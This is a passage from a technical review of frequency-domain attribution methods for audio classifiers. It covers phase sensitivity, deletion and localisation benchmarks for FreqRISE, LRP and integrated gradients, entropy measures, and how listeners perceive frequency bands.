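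However, "phase-only" speech still carries information about magnitude. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, gave conditions under which the phases alone determine a signal, and different conditions under which the magnitudes alone do. In one case Oppenheim and Lim describe, a finite-length signal with no zero-phase components can be recovered exactly from its phases, except for its overall loudness. Paliwal and Alsteris also started a new frame every eighth of a frame length. With this much overlap, the phases of neighbouring frames restrict which magnitudes are possible, so adding the frames together probably restored some of the original magnitude pattern.

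These experiments show which information is enough for people to understand speech, but a classifier may use other information. They also suggest which maps are likely to omit the information that distinguishes one word from another. A map over the Fourier transform of a one-second recording has the same limitation as the magnitude-only speech in the last two rows of the table. For shorter frames, Paliwal and Alsteris found that magnitude-only speech was about equally intelligible from 16 to 64 milliseconds and much less intelligible with longer frames. The 455-sample frames in FreqRISE last 57 milliseconds, which is within that range, but the 800-sample frames that Vielhaben and colleagues used last 100 milliseconds, which is above it.

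At that length, timing within a frame already matters to listeners. Greenberg and Arai (2001), in *The relation between speech intelligibility and the complex modulation spectrum*, cut speech into short segments and reversed each one in place, which left its magnitude spectrum unchanged. When the segments were 100 milliseconds long, listeners got only 4% of the words right.

### Why a small delay changes a score

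Phase also affects the scores themselves. Let X_k and W_k be the Fourier coefficients of a recording and of a linear model's weights, with phases α_k and β_k. For gradient times input, the short relevance formula given earlier becomes Re(X_k W̄_k). Multiplying the coefficients multiplies their magnitudes and, because of the conjugate, subtracts their phases:

$$R_k=|X_k|\,|W_k|\cos(\alpha_k-\beta_k)$$

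Suppose the weights form a 200 Hz cosine and the recording contains a steady 200 Hz tone in step with them. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the relevance of 200 Hz is 1. One cycle lasts 5 milliseconds, so if the tone starts 1.25 milliseconds later, it is a quarter of a cycle behind and the relevance is 0. The relevance is −1 with a delay of 2.5 milliseconds and 1 again with a delay of 5 milliseconds. All four versions sound the same. Sound travels about 43 centimetres through air in 1.25 milliseconds, so moving the microphone back by that distance would remove the peak from the relevance map.

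The zero is correct for that recording, because deleting the tone would leave the model's output at zero, but a person reading the map might wrongly conclude that the model ignores 200 Hz. Higher frequencies are even more sensitive to timing. For a 2,000 Hz tone, a quarter of a cycle is 0.125 milliseconds, or one sample at 8,000 samples per second.

Averaging maps over many recordings doesn't solve the problem for a linear model. If the tones start at random points in their cycles, the positive and negative scores cancel, and the frequency that determines every output has an average relevance of zero.

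### How pooling over time weakens the effect

Most audio networks are less sensitive to delays than this, because they apply the same filters throughout the recording and then pool the results over time. In the one-filter network that Kechris and colleagues analysed, a delay shifts the filter's positive responses in time but doesn't change their average, so the tone's frequency keeps its score of ab/π however long the delay.

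This generalises to any network whose output stays the same when the recording is delayed, with samples that leave one end re-entering at the other. The slopes of such a network's output move with the sound. If c is the sequence of slopes and C_k its Fourier transform, a delay of d samples multiplies both X_k and C_k by e^{−2πikd/N}. This factor cancels when X_k is multiplied by the conjugate of C_k, so the map doesn't change. In the linear model, the relevance changed because the weights stayed fixed while the sound moved.

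Real networks meet this condition only partly. Pooling over four samples at 8,000 samples per second covers a full cycle of a 2,000 Hz tone but only a tenth of a cycle at 200 Hz, so it removes much less of the output's dependence on position at low frequencies. Dense layers, which give each position its own weights, can also reintroduce that dependence. But a network can learn to ignore phase without any pooling. The small network that Vielhaben and colleagues trained on synthetic sinusoids with random phases had only dense layers, yet it identified the frequencies with 99.9% accuracy when there was little noise.

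Pooling over time removes the effect of delaying the whole sound, but the network's output can still depend on the relative phases of the sound's frequencies. If the filter in the one-filter network passes every frequency unchanged, the output for the sweep is about 40 times the output for the click, although the two sounds have the same magnitudes. A network that squared the filter's responses instead of setting negative ones to zero would give equal outputs, because the average of the squares depends only on the magnitudes.

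Researchers can check how much of this applies to their own network by delaying a recording by a millisecond or two and recomputing the map. If the label stays the same but the peaks move or change sign, the scores depend on a property that listeners can't hear.

### Ways of handling phase

Explanation methods handle phase in different ways, and their scores answer different questions.

| Treatment | Example | Question it answers |
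|---|---|---|
| Add the scores of the real and imaginary parts | DFT-LRP, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients | How much did this frequency, with the phase it has, contribute to the output? |
| Mask the whole coefficient | FreqRISE, FreqReX | What happens to the output if this wave is missing? |
| Compare the coefficient before and after optimisation | Fast Fourier Correlation | Does the improved recording still contain this wave, in step with the original? |
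| Score magnitude and phase separately | Slopes with respect to each | Would the output change if this wave were louder, or if it came earlier or later? |

The relevance scores of the real and imaginary parts need to be added because each score alone depends on where the recording starts. Suppose a network ignores delays and a tone gets a total relevance of 1. If the tone starts at its peak, the real part gets the whole score, and if it starts a quarter of a cycle later, the imaginary part does. The split changes even though the network ignores timing, so neither part's score measures how much timing matters to the network.

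Adding the parts gives a score for magnitude at the current phase. For gradient times input, the sum equals |X_k| times the slope of the output with respect to |X_k|, with the phase held fixed. The corresponding slope for phase in a linear model is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \alpha_k}=-|X_k|\,|W_k|\sin(\alpha_k-\beta_k)$$

for a single coefficient. For the 200 Hz tone with its 1.25-millisecond delay, the magnitude score is zero but the phase slope is at its largest. Together they show that the model does use 200 Hz and that this tone is out of step. If a frequency is absent from the weights, both are zero. Squaring the two numbers, adding them and taking the square root gives |X_k||W_k|, which no delay can change. In a nonlinear model this combined score still describes only the slopes at one recording.

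The slope of the output with respect to phase is a rate of change per radian, so it can't be read as a share of the output. Converting it to a contribution requires a baseline, and phase has no value that means "absent". Setting a wave's phase to zero only shifts it in time, whereas setting its magnitude to zero removes it. When Oppenheim and Lim set every phase in a spoken sentence to zero, nobody could understand it, even though every frequency was still at full strength.

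Integrated gradients with silence as the baseline avoids this problem only by giving phase no credit. On a straight path from silence to the recording, every coefficient grows from zero to its full size without changing phase. If the method scored magnitudes and phases as separate inputs, every phase would therefore get zero for any model, even one that separates a click from a sweep. A more informative baseline would have the same magnitudes as the recording but different phases, such as the recording played backwards. The total change in output would then be due to phase.

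Masking has a similar limitation. It removes a coefficient's magnitude and phase together, so a fall in confidence doesn't show whether the model depended on the frequency's strength or its timing. The remaining frequencies keep their phases. Oppenheim and Lim point out that filtering of this kind, which changes only magnitudes, tends to leave brief events at their original times even when it distorts the magnitudes badly. A mask can therefore remove much of a spectrum and leave the rhythm of a word intact.

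Liu and colleagues argue that Fourier features are more informative than pixels because they contain phase and frequency as well as magnitude. But their Fast Fourier Correlation score combines all three into one number. A frequency that the optimisation keeps at full strength but shifts by a quarter of a cycle gets −|F_k|, the same score as if it had been removed. The score therefore can't distinguish a frequency that the network may depend on, only slightly earlier or later, from one that it would perform better without.

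Oppenheim and Lim's exchange of phases could be adapted to test a classifier directly. A researcher could combine the magnitudes of a recording labelled "three" with the phases of one labelled "seven", and vice versa, then run the classifier on both sounds. If the predicted label follows the phases, a chart of relevance against frequency omits much of what the classifier uses. The combined sounds are unnatural, so the test is more convincing if the classifier still assigns its prediction a high probability.

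### A score for phase in synthetic speech

Phase matters in detecting synthetic speech because some vocoders, the programs that produce the final waveform, don't model it. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built from five small models, each trained to recognise one kind of flaw. One detects degraded phase, and the others detect inconsistent pitch, oversmoothed spectra, inconsistent energy and tonal artefacts.

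The phase model is a convolutional network whose only input is the unwrapped phase, meaning phase angles without the artificial jumps at each full turn. Negroni and colleagues trained it on pairs consisting of a real speech recording and its minimum-phase reconstruction, in which the magnitudes determine the phases. They used pairs so that the simulated flaw would be the only difference between the two recordings, which prevents the model from learning other differences between real and fake speech.

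Negroni and colleagues then convert each model's output into a log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the recording is fake and if it is real. A value of 0 favours neither, and log 3 means the evidence is three times as probable if the recording is fake. The basic version of the detector adds the five values and compares the sum with a threshold, so the contribution of phase to the decision is known exactly and doesn't have to be estimated after training.

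This indicates whether the phase of the recording as a whole looks synthetic, which a frequency map can't do. It doesn't show which frequencies or moments made the phase look synthetic, and the phase model is itself a neural network. The sum also assumes that the five kinds of evidence are independent given whether the recording is real or fake, so a flaw that affects two models can count twice. The values are reliable only if the calibration recordings resemble those under examination. Because the phase model was trained on minimum-phase speech, a low score doesn't rule out other phase errors. Negroni and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report that the models detect meaningful signs of synthesis from several kinds of speech generator.

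### Models without phase, and turning explanations into sound

Phase can't affect a model that receives only magnitudes. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on the magnitudes of the Fourier transforms of AudioMNIST recordings and compared it with a waveform network of the same architecture. The magnitude network recognised the speaker's sex with 98% accuracy, against 92% for the waveform network, so this task doesn't seem to need phase. Such a network would produce the same output and the same attribution map for a word played forwards or backwards.

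Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the two networks learned different strategies because their relevance scores had an average correlation of only 0.43. Part of the difference could also come from phase, since only the waveform network's scores depend on whether each frequency component is in phase with the network's gradient. Delaying the recordings slightly and recomputing the waveform maps would show how much phase contributes.

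Phase becomes a problem again when someone wants to listen to an explanation of a magnitude model. A map over magnitudes can weight the spectrum, but converting the result into sound requires a phase for every coefficient, which the model can't provide because its input contains no phase. Masks on the complex coefficients of a waveform avoid this problem because each coefficient they keep has its own phase.

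Paliwal and Alsteris found that speech with random phases remained intelligible in 32-millisecond Hamming frames (84.2%) but not in frames of about a second (14.1%). Random phases would therefore make an explanation based on one long Fourier transform unintelligible even if its relevance scores were perfect.

The usual alternative is to reuse the phases of the original recording. Peer and Gerkmann tested something similar with a network that removes noise from speech by estimating both magnitudes and phases. They combined the estimated magnitudes with the phases of the noisy recording. With 32-millisecond frames, this worked about as well as using the estimated phases, but with 4-millisecond frames it was clearly worse. Ratings from ten listeners largely agreed with the automatic measures.

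But reusing the original phases can make an explanation sound better than it is. The phase-only tests set every magnitude to one, as would happen if an uninformative relevance map replaced the magnitudes. Listeners still identified most of the consonants at every window and frame length in the table. If people recognise a word in a sonified explanation, they may be recognising it from the original phases rather than from the relevance scores. A fair comparison would also play them a version with the same phases but shuffled relevance scores.

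## Tests of whether frequency attributions match the model

Nobody can look up which frequencies a trained network uses on a real recording, so researchers test frequency attributions indirectly. In a localisation test, they train a network on synthetic signals and check whether the attribution map highlights the frequencies that define the label. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-ranked frequencies from real recordings and measure how fast the network's confidence falls. Many studies also report complexity, which measures how widely relevance is spread across the map.

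### Localisation on synthetic signals

Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining time series models using frequency masking*, an early version of the FreqRISE study, reused the four-frequency detection task that Vielhaben and colleagues had designed, in which each combination of the four frequencies is a separate label. If K frequencies belong to the label, the test takes the K highest-scoring frequencies in the map and counts the correct ones:

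$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|\text{top } K \cap k^*|}{K}$$

Here k* is the set of frequencies that belong to the label. Brüsch and colleagues trained one network on low-noise signals and another on high-noise signals.

| Method | Network trained with little noise | Network trained with strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 99.1% | 52.4% |
| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% |
| FreqRISE | 100% | 100% |

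Brüsch and colleagues conclude that noise in the data disrupts IG and LRP but not FreqRISE, probably because FreqRISE doesn't use gradients. However, the test signals in the early version contained no noise. Only the networks differed, and both classified the signals perfectly. A network trained on noisy signals may respond weakly to frequencies outside the chosen four and still label every signal correctly. IG and LRP could then be detecting a real response that the test counts as an error.

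The test assumes that the network uses only the intended frequencies. Vielhaben and colleagues justify this by the simplicity of the task and an accuracy close to 100%, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. The list of correct answers is also incomplete. A signal labelled {5, 16, 53} must lack the fourth frequency, 32, so the network has to detect its absence. The test doesn't count 32 as relevant, and the methods couldn't show its relevance anyway, because masking can't remove an absent frequency and IG with a silent baseline gives it a score of zero.

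The choice of measure can also change which method scores best. IG and LRP had tied on λ, the share of positive relevance on the correct frequencies, even with strong noise. But λ can be high when rank accuracy is low. Suppose the two frequencies that define the label score 50 and 1, and an irrelevant one scores 2. Then λ is 0.96, but rank accuracy is only 50% because the irrelevant frequency outranks one of the relevant ones. FreqRISE has the opposite problem because it gives irrelevant frequencies high scores. If the two relevant peaks scored 1 and the other 1,279 bins scored 0.75, as in the earlier two-peak example, rank accuracy would be perfect but λ would be about 0.002.

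Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on Fast Fourier Correlation, giving each class its own signal and adding increasing amounts of noise. For signals with values between −1.8 and 1.8, the top-scoring features matched the correct ones exactly in over 90% of cases up to a noise variance of 5. Above that level, the explanations lost accuracy faster than the network did, and the method identified the wrong frequencies for some signals that the network still classified correctly.

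### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test doesn't require knowing in advance which features are relevant. Brüsch and colleagues ranked the features of each AudioMNIST recording by relevance, set the top 5%, 10% and so on to zero, and averaged the network's probability for the true class over 1,000 recordings. The score is the area under the curve of that average against the share of features removed. A lower score is better because removing relevant features should reduce the probability. An insertion test starts from silence and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a higher score is better.

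Insertion and deletion tests measure different properties. If a network needs only one of two peaks, inserting either one restores its confidence, but deleting one has no effect until the other is also deleted. Neither test checks the size or sign of individual scores, because both use only their ranking.

In the revised version of the FreqRISE study, which deleted up to half of the features, the scores for spoken digits were as follows.

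| Method | Frequency | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| LRP | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| FreqRISE | 0.119 | 0.076 |

FreqRISE did best in both domains, though the unequal frames may account for part of its larger time-frequency lead. It also has an advantage in this test because it removes frequencies the same way the deletion test does, by setting bins to zero. If zeroing a bin creates an artefact that lowers the network's confidence, FreqRISE gives the bin a high score and the test counts that score as correct. LRP doesn't have this advantage because it never alters the recording. Repeating the deletion test with band filters would show how much of FreqRISE's lead remains.

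The methods scored similarly when the task was to classify the speaker's sex. The early version, which deleted up to 95% of the features, gives frequency scores of 0.428 for IG, 0.431 for LRP and 0.414 for FreqRISE. These scores are higher than those for digits partly because a network that gets no information from the remaining sound still gives the true class an average probability of about 0.5 with two sexes, compared with about 0.1 with ten digits.

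After removing the top 5% of frequencies in FreqRISE's ranking, the mean probability of the speaker's true sex was 0.434. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, a network that had only lost the relevant information would average 0.5. The lower figure suggests that some edited recordings resembled those of the opposite sex. For example, removing a man's fundamental at 120 Hz leaves his second harmonic as the lowest peak, at 240 Hz, which is within the range of female fundamentals. A deletion test therefore can't distinguish between removing evidence for one label and creating evidence for another.

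With time-frequency maps, removing the top 5% of features still left the probability at 0.836, and FreqRISE scored 0.525, worse than IG (0.389) and LRP (0.420). Brüsch and colleagues suggest that the time axis adds needless complexity, because pitch alone identifies the speaker's sex. A calculation for random masks supports this. Suppose the network can recognise the sex from any short stretch of the fundamental. In a half-second word, the fundamental passes through about 12 cells of the mask grid, each lasting 40 milliseconds. A mask that keeps each cell with probability ½ removes all 12 only once in 4,096 times. The cells that matter would then score only about 0.02% above the rest, much less than the chance variation of about 1% with 10,000 masks.

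The deletion steps are too coarse to test finer details, such as which harmonic matters most. The first 5% of the 4,001 bins is 200 bins. If a fundamental drifts over 10 Hz, its second harmonic drifts over 20 Hz and its third over 30 Hz, so 200 bins can cover the fundamental and at least the next three harmonics. Two methods that rank these harmonics differently can therefore get almost identical scores.

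### Which domain does best?

Vielhaben and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on their spoken-digit network. They also compared domains, counting removed features as a share of each domain's total. "Gradient" in the table means the size of the slopes, not multiplied by the input.

| Method | Insertion: frequency | Insertion: time | Insertion: time-frequency | Deletion: frequency | Deletion: time | Deletion: time-frequency |
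|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| IG | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

No domain was best for every attribution method. LRP did best in the time domain on insertion and equally well in the time and frequency domains on deletion. IG and gradient times input did best in the time-frequency domain on both tests, while gradients did best in the time domain. Within each domain, LRP was best or tied for best. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons between domains, because methods compared within one domain are tested with the same kind of deletion.

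These areas aren't comparable with those in the FreqRISE study because Vielhaben and colleagues plotted the share of removed features on a square-root scale. The first 1% of features takes up 10% of the axis, and the first 25% takes up half. This gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where an explanation is most useful.

Vielhaben and colleagues warn against ranking domains by these scores, because deletion produces unnatural inputs and the artefacts may differ between domains. They trust the early part of each curve more, because little of the input has been deleted at that point. The curves for the time-frequency and frequency domains change steeply in this early part.

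Kechris and colleagues extended the FreqRISE benchmark to more domains in 2026. They scored Cross-domain Integrated Gradients on AudioMNIST in domains including wavelets and the complex cepstrum. Lower scores are again better.

| Domain | Digits | Speaker's sex |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.190 | 0.446 |
| Time-frequency | 0.099 | 0.429 |
| Haar wavelets | 0.254 | 0.603 |
| Complex cepstrum | 0.097 | 0.505 |

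Kechris and colleagues conclude that the best domain depends on the task, since the cepstrum did best for digits and the time-frequency domain for sex. But the cepstrum's lead over the time-frequency domain is only 0.002, and the domains differ in how much damage a deletion does. Removing a Fourier coefficient takes out one wave, while removing a cepstral coefficient subtracts a ripple from the logarithm of the whole spectrum, which multiplies every frequency by some factor. A low score in the cepstrum may partly reflect this wider damage.

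The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the method. For the Fourier transform, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients is mathematically the same as IG with a virtual inspection layer. Yet on digits, Kechris and colleagues report 0.190 for their own version and 0.252 for the other, a score they copied from the published study by Brüsch and colleagues. The two scores may come from different trained networks, test recordings or numerical settings. They differ by about twice as much as 0.190 differs from FreqRISE's quoted score of 0.160. FreqRISE's score for sex on time-frequency maps also changed, from 0.525 in the early version to 0.423 in the quoted figures, while IG and LRP stayed at 0.389 and 0.420. Rankings based on differences of a few hundredths are therefore weak evidence unless one team has run all the methods on the same network.

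### Complexity

To measure complexity, researchers convert the relevance scores into shares p_k that add up to one and compute their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If relevance is divided equally among m features, the entropy H is ln m, so e^H gives an effective number of features. On the synthetic signals with little noise, IG's entropy of 1.10 corresponds to about 3 frequencies. FreqRISE's entropy of 7.09 corresponds to about 1,200 of the 1,281 frequencies, although its top-ranked frequencies were all correct. The background score causes this high entropy. For spoken digits, removing the lowest scores brought the entropy of FreqRISE's frequency maps close to that of LRP's, and FreqRISE still had a better deletion score. FreqRISE's time-frequency maps remained more complex than those of the other methods.

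Low entropy makes a map easier to describe, but the measure doesn't involve the network, so a map with all its relevance on one arbitrary frequency would have a perfect score. The wavelet maps that Kechris and colleagues computed had an entropy of about 1.3 on both tasks, equivalent to an even spread over fewer than four coefficients. They were the simplest maps in the benchmark and had the worst deletion scores.

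Entropy is also unreliable for comparing domains. For LRP on spoken digits, Vielhaben and colleagues found the highest entropy in the time-frequency domain, while Brüsch and colleagues found the lowest there (4.67, compared with 5.84 in the frequency domain). Vielhaben and colleagues counted about 40,000 cells in each time-frequency map. Brüsch and colleagues used unpadded frames for LRP, which give only about 4,000 cells, and this difference could explain much of the reversal.

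### Does a map say more than the spectrum?

Brüsch and colleagues noticed that LRP marked most of the time-frequency map of a spoken "nine" as important, seemingly in order of the signal's amplitude. They remark that this isn't very useful as an explanation. A plain spectrogram would show the same pattern without any network.

Some resemblance to the spectrum follows from the formulas. For gradient times input, a score is the magnitude of the frequency multiplied by a factor that depends on the network. Suppose the network is linear and its weights are random numbers with variance σ². The network's factor then has the same typical size at every frequency, and for all but the two unpaired bins the standard deviation of the score is

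$$\text{sd}(R_k) = \frac{\sigma\,|y_k|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In an untrained network, a harmonic 20 times as strong as the background typically gets an attribution score 20 times as large, whether positive or negative, so attribution peaks at a speaker's harmonics are not evidence that a network has learned to use them.

Researchers can check whether a map depends on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputing the map. If the map barely changes, it mostly describes the recording. Kechris and colleagues cite a related 2018 analysis by Adebayo and colleagues, which showed that integrated gradients on a minimal image network can act as an edge detector and produce misleading maps. They respond with their closed-form result for a single sinusoid, in which the score, ab/π, includes the filter's gain b. But the score is also proportional to the amplitude a, so a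 loud tone that the filter barely passes can score as high as a faint one that it passes fully.

The FreqRISE study doesn't include a test with random weights. In such a test, frequency maps from the trained and randomised networks may look similar only because both contain the input's spectrum. Comparing signed scores, or dividing each score by the frequency's magnitude before comparing, would help avoid this problem.

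Another check is to run the deletion test with frequencies ranked by amplitude. Amplitude is a demanding baseline because the Fourier waves are orthogonal, so deleting the K bins with the highest amplitude removes more energy than deleting any other K bins. Brüsch and colleagues plotted deletion curves for amplitude and for random order, but their table of scores covers only IG, LRP and the masking methods. They therefore don't report a number for how much an attribution improves on amplitude alone.

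Vielhaben and colleagues' results suggest that the spectrum itself contributes a lot to deletion scores, where lower is better. In the frequency domain, plain gradients scored 0.59, and gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.38. LRP scored 0.28, but without an amplitude baseline it isn't clear whether LRP describes the network better or just follows loudness more closely.

Liu and colleagues include a random-order baseline, for images. They delete features from most to least important, and separately in the reverse order, and measure the loss of confidence each time. The score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. Higher is better, and random order scores close to zero. These are the results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

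| Ranking | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Fourier Correlation | 6.59 | 6.76 |
| Energy of each frequency | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| Order of frequency alone | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| Best method on pixels | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| Best Fourier-transformed pixel map | 3.23 | 3.35 |

The energy ranking doesn't use the network, yet it gets 96% of the score of Liu and colleagues' method with ResNet and 93% with VGG. Most of the method's advantage over the pixel methods therefore doesn't depend on information about the network. Liu and colleagues take their method's higher score as evidence that energy can't explain its results, but it shows only that energy can't explain all of them.

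In another experiment, they deleted between 0.01% and 0.1% of the frequencies from misclassified photographs to test whether the network would then label them correctly. Fast Fourier Correlation corrected 25 to 28% of the errors, compared with 20 to 22% for deletion in order of frequency and 3% for random deletion. Its results did not differ significantly from those of deletion by energy. These results may not apply to audio, where energy is distributed differently. For heart sounds, Liu and colleagues plot curves only for their own method. The curves show that the network needs few frequencies, but not that the method selects them better than ranking by loudness would.

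Random deletion is a weak baseline when a few frequencies dominate a signal. Kechris and colleagues tested a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the 3% or so of frequencies ranked most relevant changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 9 for a random 3%. But a clean pulse signal has one strong peak at the heart rate and a weaker one at twice that rate, and a random 3% will usually miss both. Deleting the strongest 3% would be a more informative comparison.

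### When two methods disagree about one recording

Brüsch and colleagues applied FreqRISE and LRP to the same network's decisions about speakers' sex. On one recording of a male speaker, FreqRISE gave most of the relevance to the fundamental frequency, while LRP gave most of it to the second harmonic.

Knowledge about voices isn't enough to choose between them. Doubling the usual ranges for the fundamental gives second harmonics of 170 to 310 Hz for men and 330 to 510 Hz for women. These ranges don't overlap either, so a network could learn to recognise the speaker's sex from the second harmonic. It would have to distinguish a man's second harmonic from a woman's fundamental, which it could do by checking for energy at lower frequencies.

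Both maps can be correct because the methods measure different things. Suppose a and h are the strengths of the fundamental and the second harmonic, each equal to 1 in the original recording, and the network's output for "male" is

$$f(a,h) = \min(4a,\,1) + 0.5h$$

The response to the fundamental reaches its maximum at a quarter of the fundamental's original strength. The output is 1.5 with both components, 1 with the fundamental alone, 0.5 with the harmonic alone, and 0 with neither. FreqRISE averages the output over masks that keep a component, which gives 1.25 for the fundamental and 1 for the harmonic. Gradient times input gives 0 for the fundamental, because making it slightly louder or quieter doesn't change the output, and 0.5 for the harmonic. LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input if it assigns part of the relevance to the network's constants.

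In this example, FreqRISE correctly shows that the fundamental does more than the harmonic to keep the output high when other parts are missing. LRP correctly shows that only the harmonic affects the output near the original recording. IG gives 1 to the fundamental and 0.5 to the harmonic because its path starts from silence and includes the part where the fundamental still affects the output.

The disagreement in the real clip could also have other causes. LRP's score depends on phase, so the fundamental may have scored low because it was out of phase with the network's slopes. FreqRISE's mask grid has points about 20 Hz apart. If the fundamental drifts by 10 Hz, one point can cover most of it, but the second harmonic drifts by 20 Hz and spreads over more points. Masking one point then removes less of the harmonic, which lowers its score.

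A researcher can narrow down the cause by running the network on the original recording and on versions that lack the fundamental, the second harmonic or both, made with band filters to limit artefacts. Running it with the fundamental at half strength would test for saturation. If halving the fundamental barely changes the output but removing it causes a large fall, the network's response saturates as in the example, and LRP's low score doesn't mean that the fundamental has no effect on the output.

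## What people can read from frequencies, and in what units

The difference between the FreqRISE and LRP maps for the male speaker is easy to discuss because both maps had peaks at frequencies with familiar names. Someone who knows about voices can recognise a fundamental and a second harmonic, and can plan an experiment that removes one of them. Most of the 4,001 bins in an AudioMNIST map have no name. How much a person can read from a map therefore depends on whether the relevance falls on patterns people recognise, and on how researchers group the scores before showing them.

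### Patterns with names

Listeners, phoneticians and sound engineers know several patterns on the frequency axis.

| Pattern | In the spectrum | What a listener notices |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental of a voice | The lowest of a series of evenly spaced peaks | The pitch of the voice |
| Harmonics | Peaks at whole-number multiples of the fundamental | The colour of the sound, or timbre |
| Formants | Broad regions where the vocal tract strengthens the harmonics | Which vowel the person is speaking |
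| Mains hum | Narrow peaks at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country, and at multiples | A steady low buzz |
| Rumble | Broad energy below about 100 Hz | Wind, traffic or someone handling the microphone |

Only the hum comes close to filling single bins. Formants, for example, cover wider regions. In a typical man's voice, the vowel in "see" has formants near 300 and 2,300 Hz, and the vowel in "father" has them near 700 and 1,100 Hz. The vocal tract determines these regions while the vocal folds determine the pitch, so the same vowel strengthens different harmonics at different pitches. A formant at 300 Hz mainly strengthens the second and third harmonics of a 120 Hz voice (240 and 360 Hz), but the first and second of a 210 Hz voice (210 and 420 Hz). If a digit classifier relies on this formant, its maps for the two speakers will peak in different bins, and only the broad outline of the peaks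 will show that the cue is the same.

Readers may also need to see the neighbouring peaks to identify a peak, as with the 240 Hz peak that could come from a man's or a woman's voice. A map that gives one peak a high score and the rest almost none hides that context, so it helps to draw the recording's spectrum behind the scores.

### Why single bins mean little to a listener

Fourier bins are evenly spaced in hertz, but people hear pitch roughly in ratios. A semitone, the step between neighbouring piano keys, is about 6% of the frequency. In a one-second recording, it covers 7 bins near 120 Hz and 178 bins near 3,000 Hz. On a chart from 0 to 4,000 Hz, the octave from 2,000 to 4,000 Hz takes up half the width if the axis is in hertz and 29% if it is in mels.

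The inner ear also works with bands. It behaves roughly like a row of overlapping filters that become wider as frequency rises. A standard approximation for the width in hertz of the filter centred on f is

$$\text{ERB}(f) = 24.7\,(1 + 0.00437f)$$

where ERB stands for equivalent rectangular bandwidth. The width is about 38 Hz at 120 Hz, 133 Hz at 1,000 Hz and 349 Hz at 3,000 Hz. Placed side by side, about 27 of these filters cover the range from 0 to 4,000 Hz. People can tell apart two tones that are much closer together than this if they hear one after the other. When both tones sound at once within the same filter, however, people find it hard to hear them separately.

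A loud component can make a weaker one at a nearby frequency inaudible, which is called masking. For example, listeners will usually miss a component at 1,030 Hz if it plays alongside a 1,000 Hz tone with ten thousand times its power. A network can still give the weaker component a large weight, because the two fall in different bins. Kelly and Chockler changed classifiers' labels with edits too small to hear. Someone who checks a frequency explanation by playing the important parts together may therefore miss the part that matters, unless the program also plays it alone and louder.

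Listeners also combine related frequency components into one sound. A frequency map lists the 33 harmonics of a 120 Hz voice below 4,000 Hz as separate findings, but people hear one voice with one pitch, often even when the fundamental is missing. With effort, they can pick out some of the lower harmonics. Those above roughly 900 Hz merge because the ear's filters there are wider than the 120 Hz spacing between harmonics.

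### What studies with people have measured

Most explanations of audio classifiers are pictures or numbers. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* lists waveform relevance, spectrogram heatmaps and feature-importance scores as the usual kinds, and gives an emergency siren detector as an example of explanation by numerical features.

In the revised 2023 version of their AudioMNIST paper, Becker and colleagues introduced audible heatmaps and compared them with visual ones in a user study. They report that the audible explanations were more interpretable.

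This result is about the format of an explanation and doesn't settle which units to use. A person can listen to a filtered recording without knowing what 240 Hz means, so success with audible heatmaps isn't evidence that people can read frequency charts. It may even be evidence against the charts. Spoken digits also favour listening, since every English speaker knows what a "seven" sounds like, while few people know the sound of a worn bearing or an uncommon bird. As with reused phases, listeners may recognise the digit from the original speech that remains in a sonified map rather than from the relevance scores.

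*Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (2021) came closer to measuring usefulness. It compared several kinds of explanation for a model that recognises emotion in voices. Saliency explanations marked the important regions of the input, cues described properties of the voice, and counterfactuals showed how the recording would differ if it expressed another emotion. The researchers ran a think-aloud study and then a controlled study of people's decisions and trust. Participants benefited from cues and counterfactuals but not from saliency.

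The researchers criticize saliency maps for pointing to a region without explaining why it is relevant. A frequency map has the same weakness. A reader can't tell from a high score at 210 Hz whether the voice was high-pitched for this speaker, high-pitched for calm speech, or simply loud. "Higher than this speaker's usual pitch" supplies the missing comparison. However, the study tested only emotion in speech, which may suit named cues unusually well because people already describe angry or sad voices by pitch, loudness and speed.

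A direct test of frequency maps could follow the same design. Each participant would see either the real map for a recording, the recording's plain spectrum, or a map with shuffled scores, and then predict which of two edits, such as removing the hum or removing the fundamental, would change the classifier's label. If the plain spectrum led to equally good predictions, people would have learned nothing useful about the model from the attribution. Asking participants which map they prefer would not test this, since people can prefer a map that leads them to wrong predictions.

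### Seven units compared

Researchers don't have to show people single bins. The alternatives group or replace the bins in ways that assume something about the sound.

| Unit | What a person gets | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single bins | Exact frequencies, thousands of scores | The cue stays at fixed frequencies |
| Bands | "Low", "middle" or "high", with limits in hertz | The band edges don't cut through a cue |
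| Harmonic groups | A score for one voice, instrument or hum | Someone knows the fundamental throughout |
| Cepstral coefficients | Pitch separated from the outline of the spectrum | Evenly spaced harmonics, one main sound |
| Wavelets | A rough frequency range and a time | The cue fits the chosen wave shape |
| Separated sources | "The drums" or "the singer", which people can play | A program can separate the sources cleanly |
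| Prototypes | Training recordings that resemble this one | People can hear what the recordings share |

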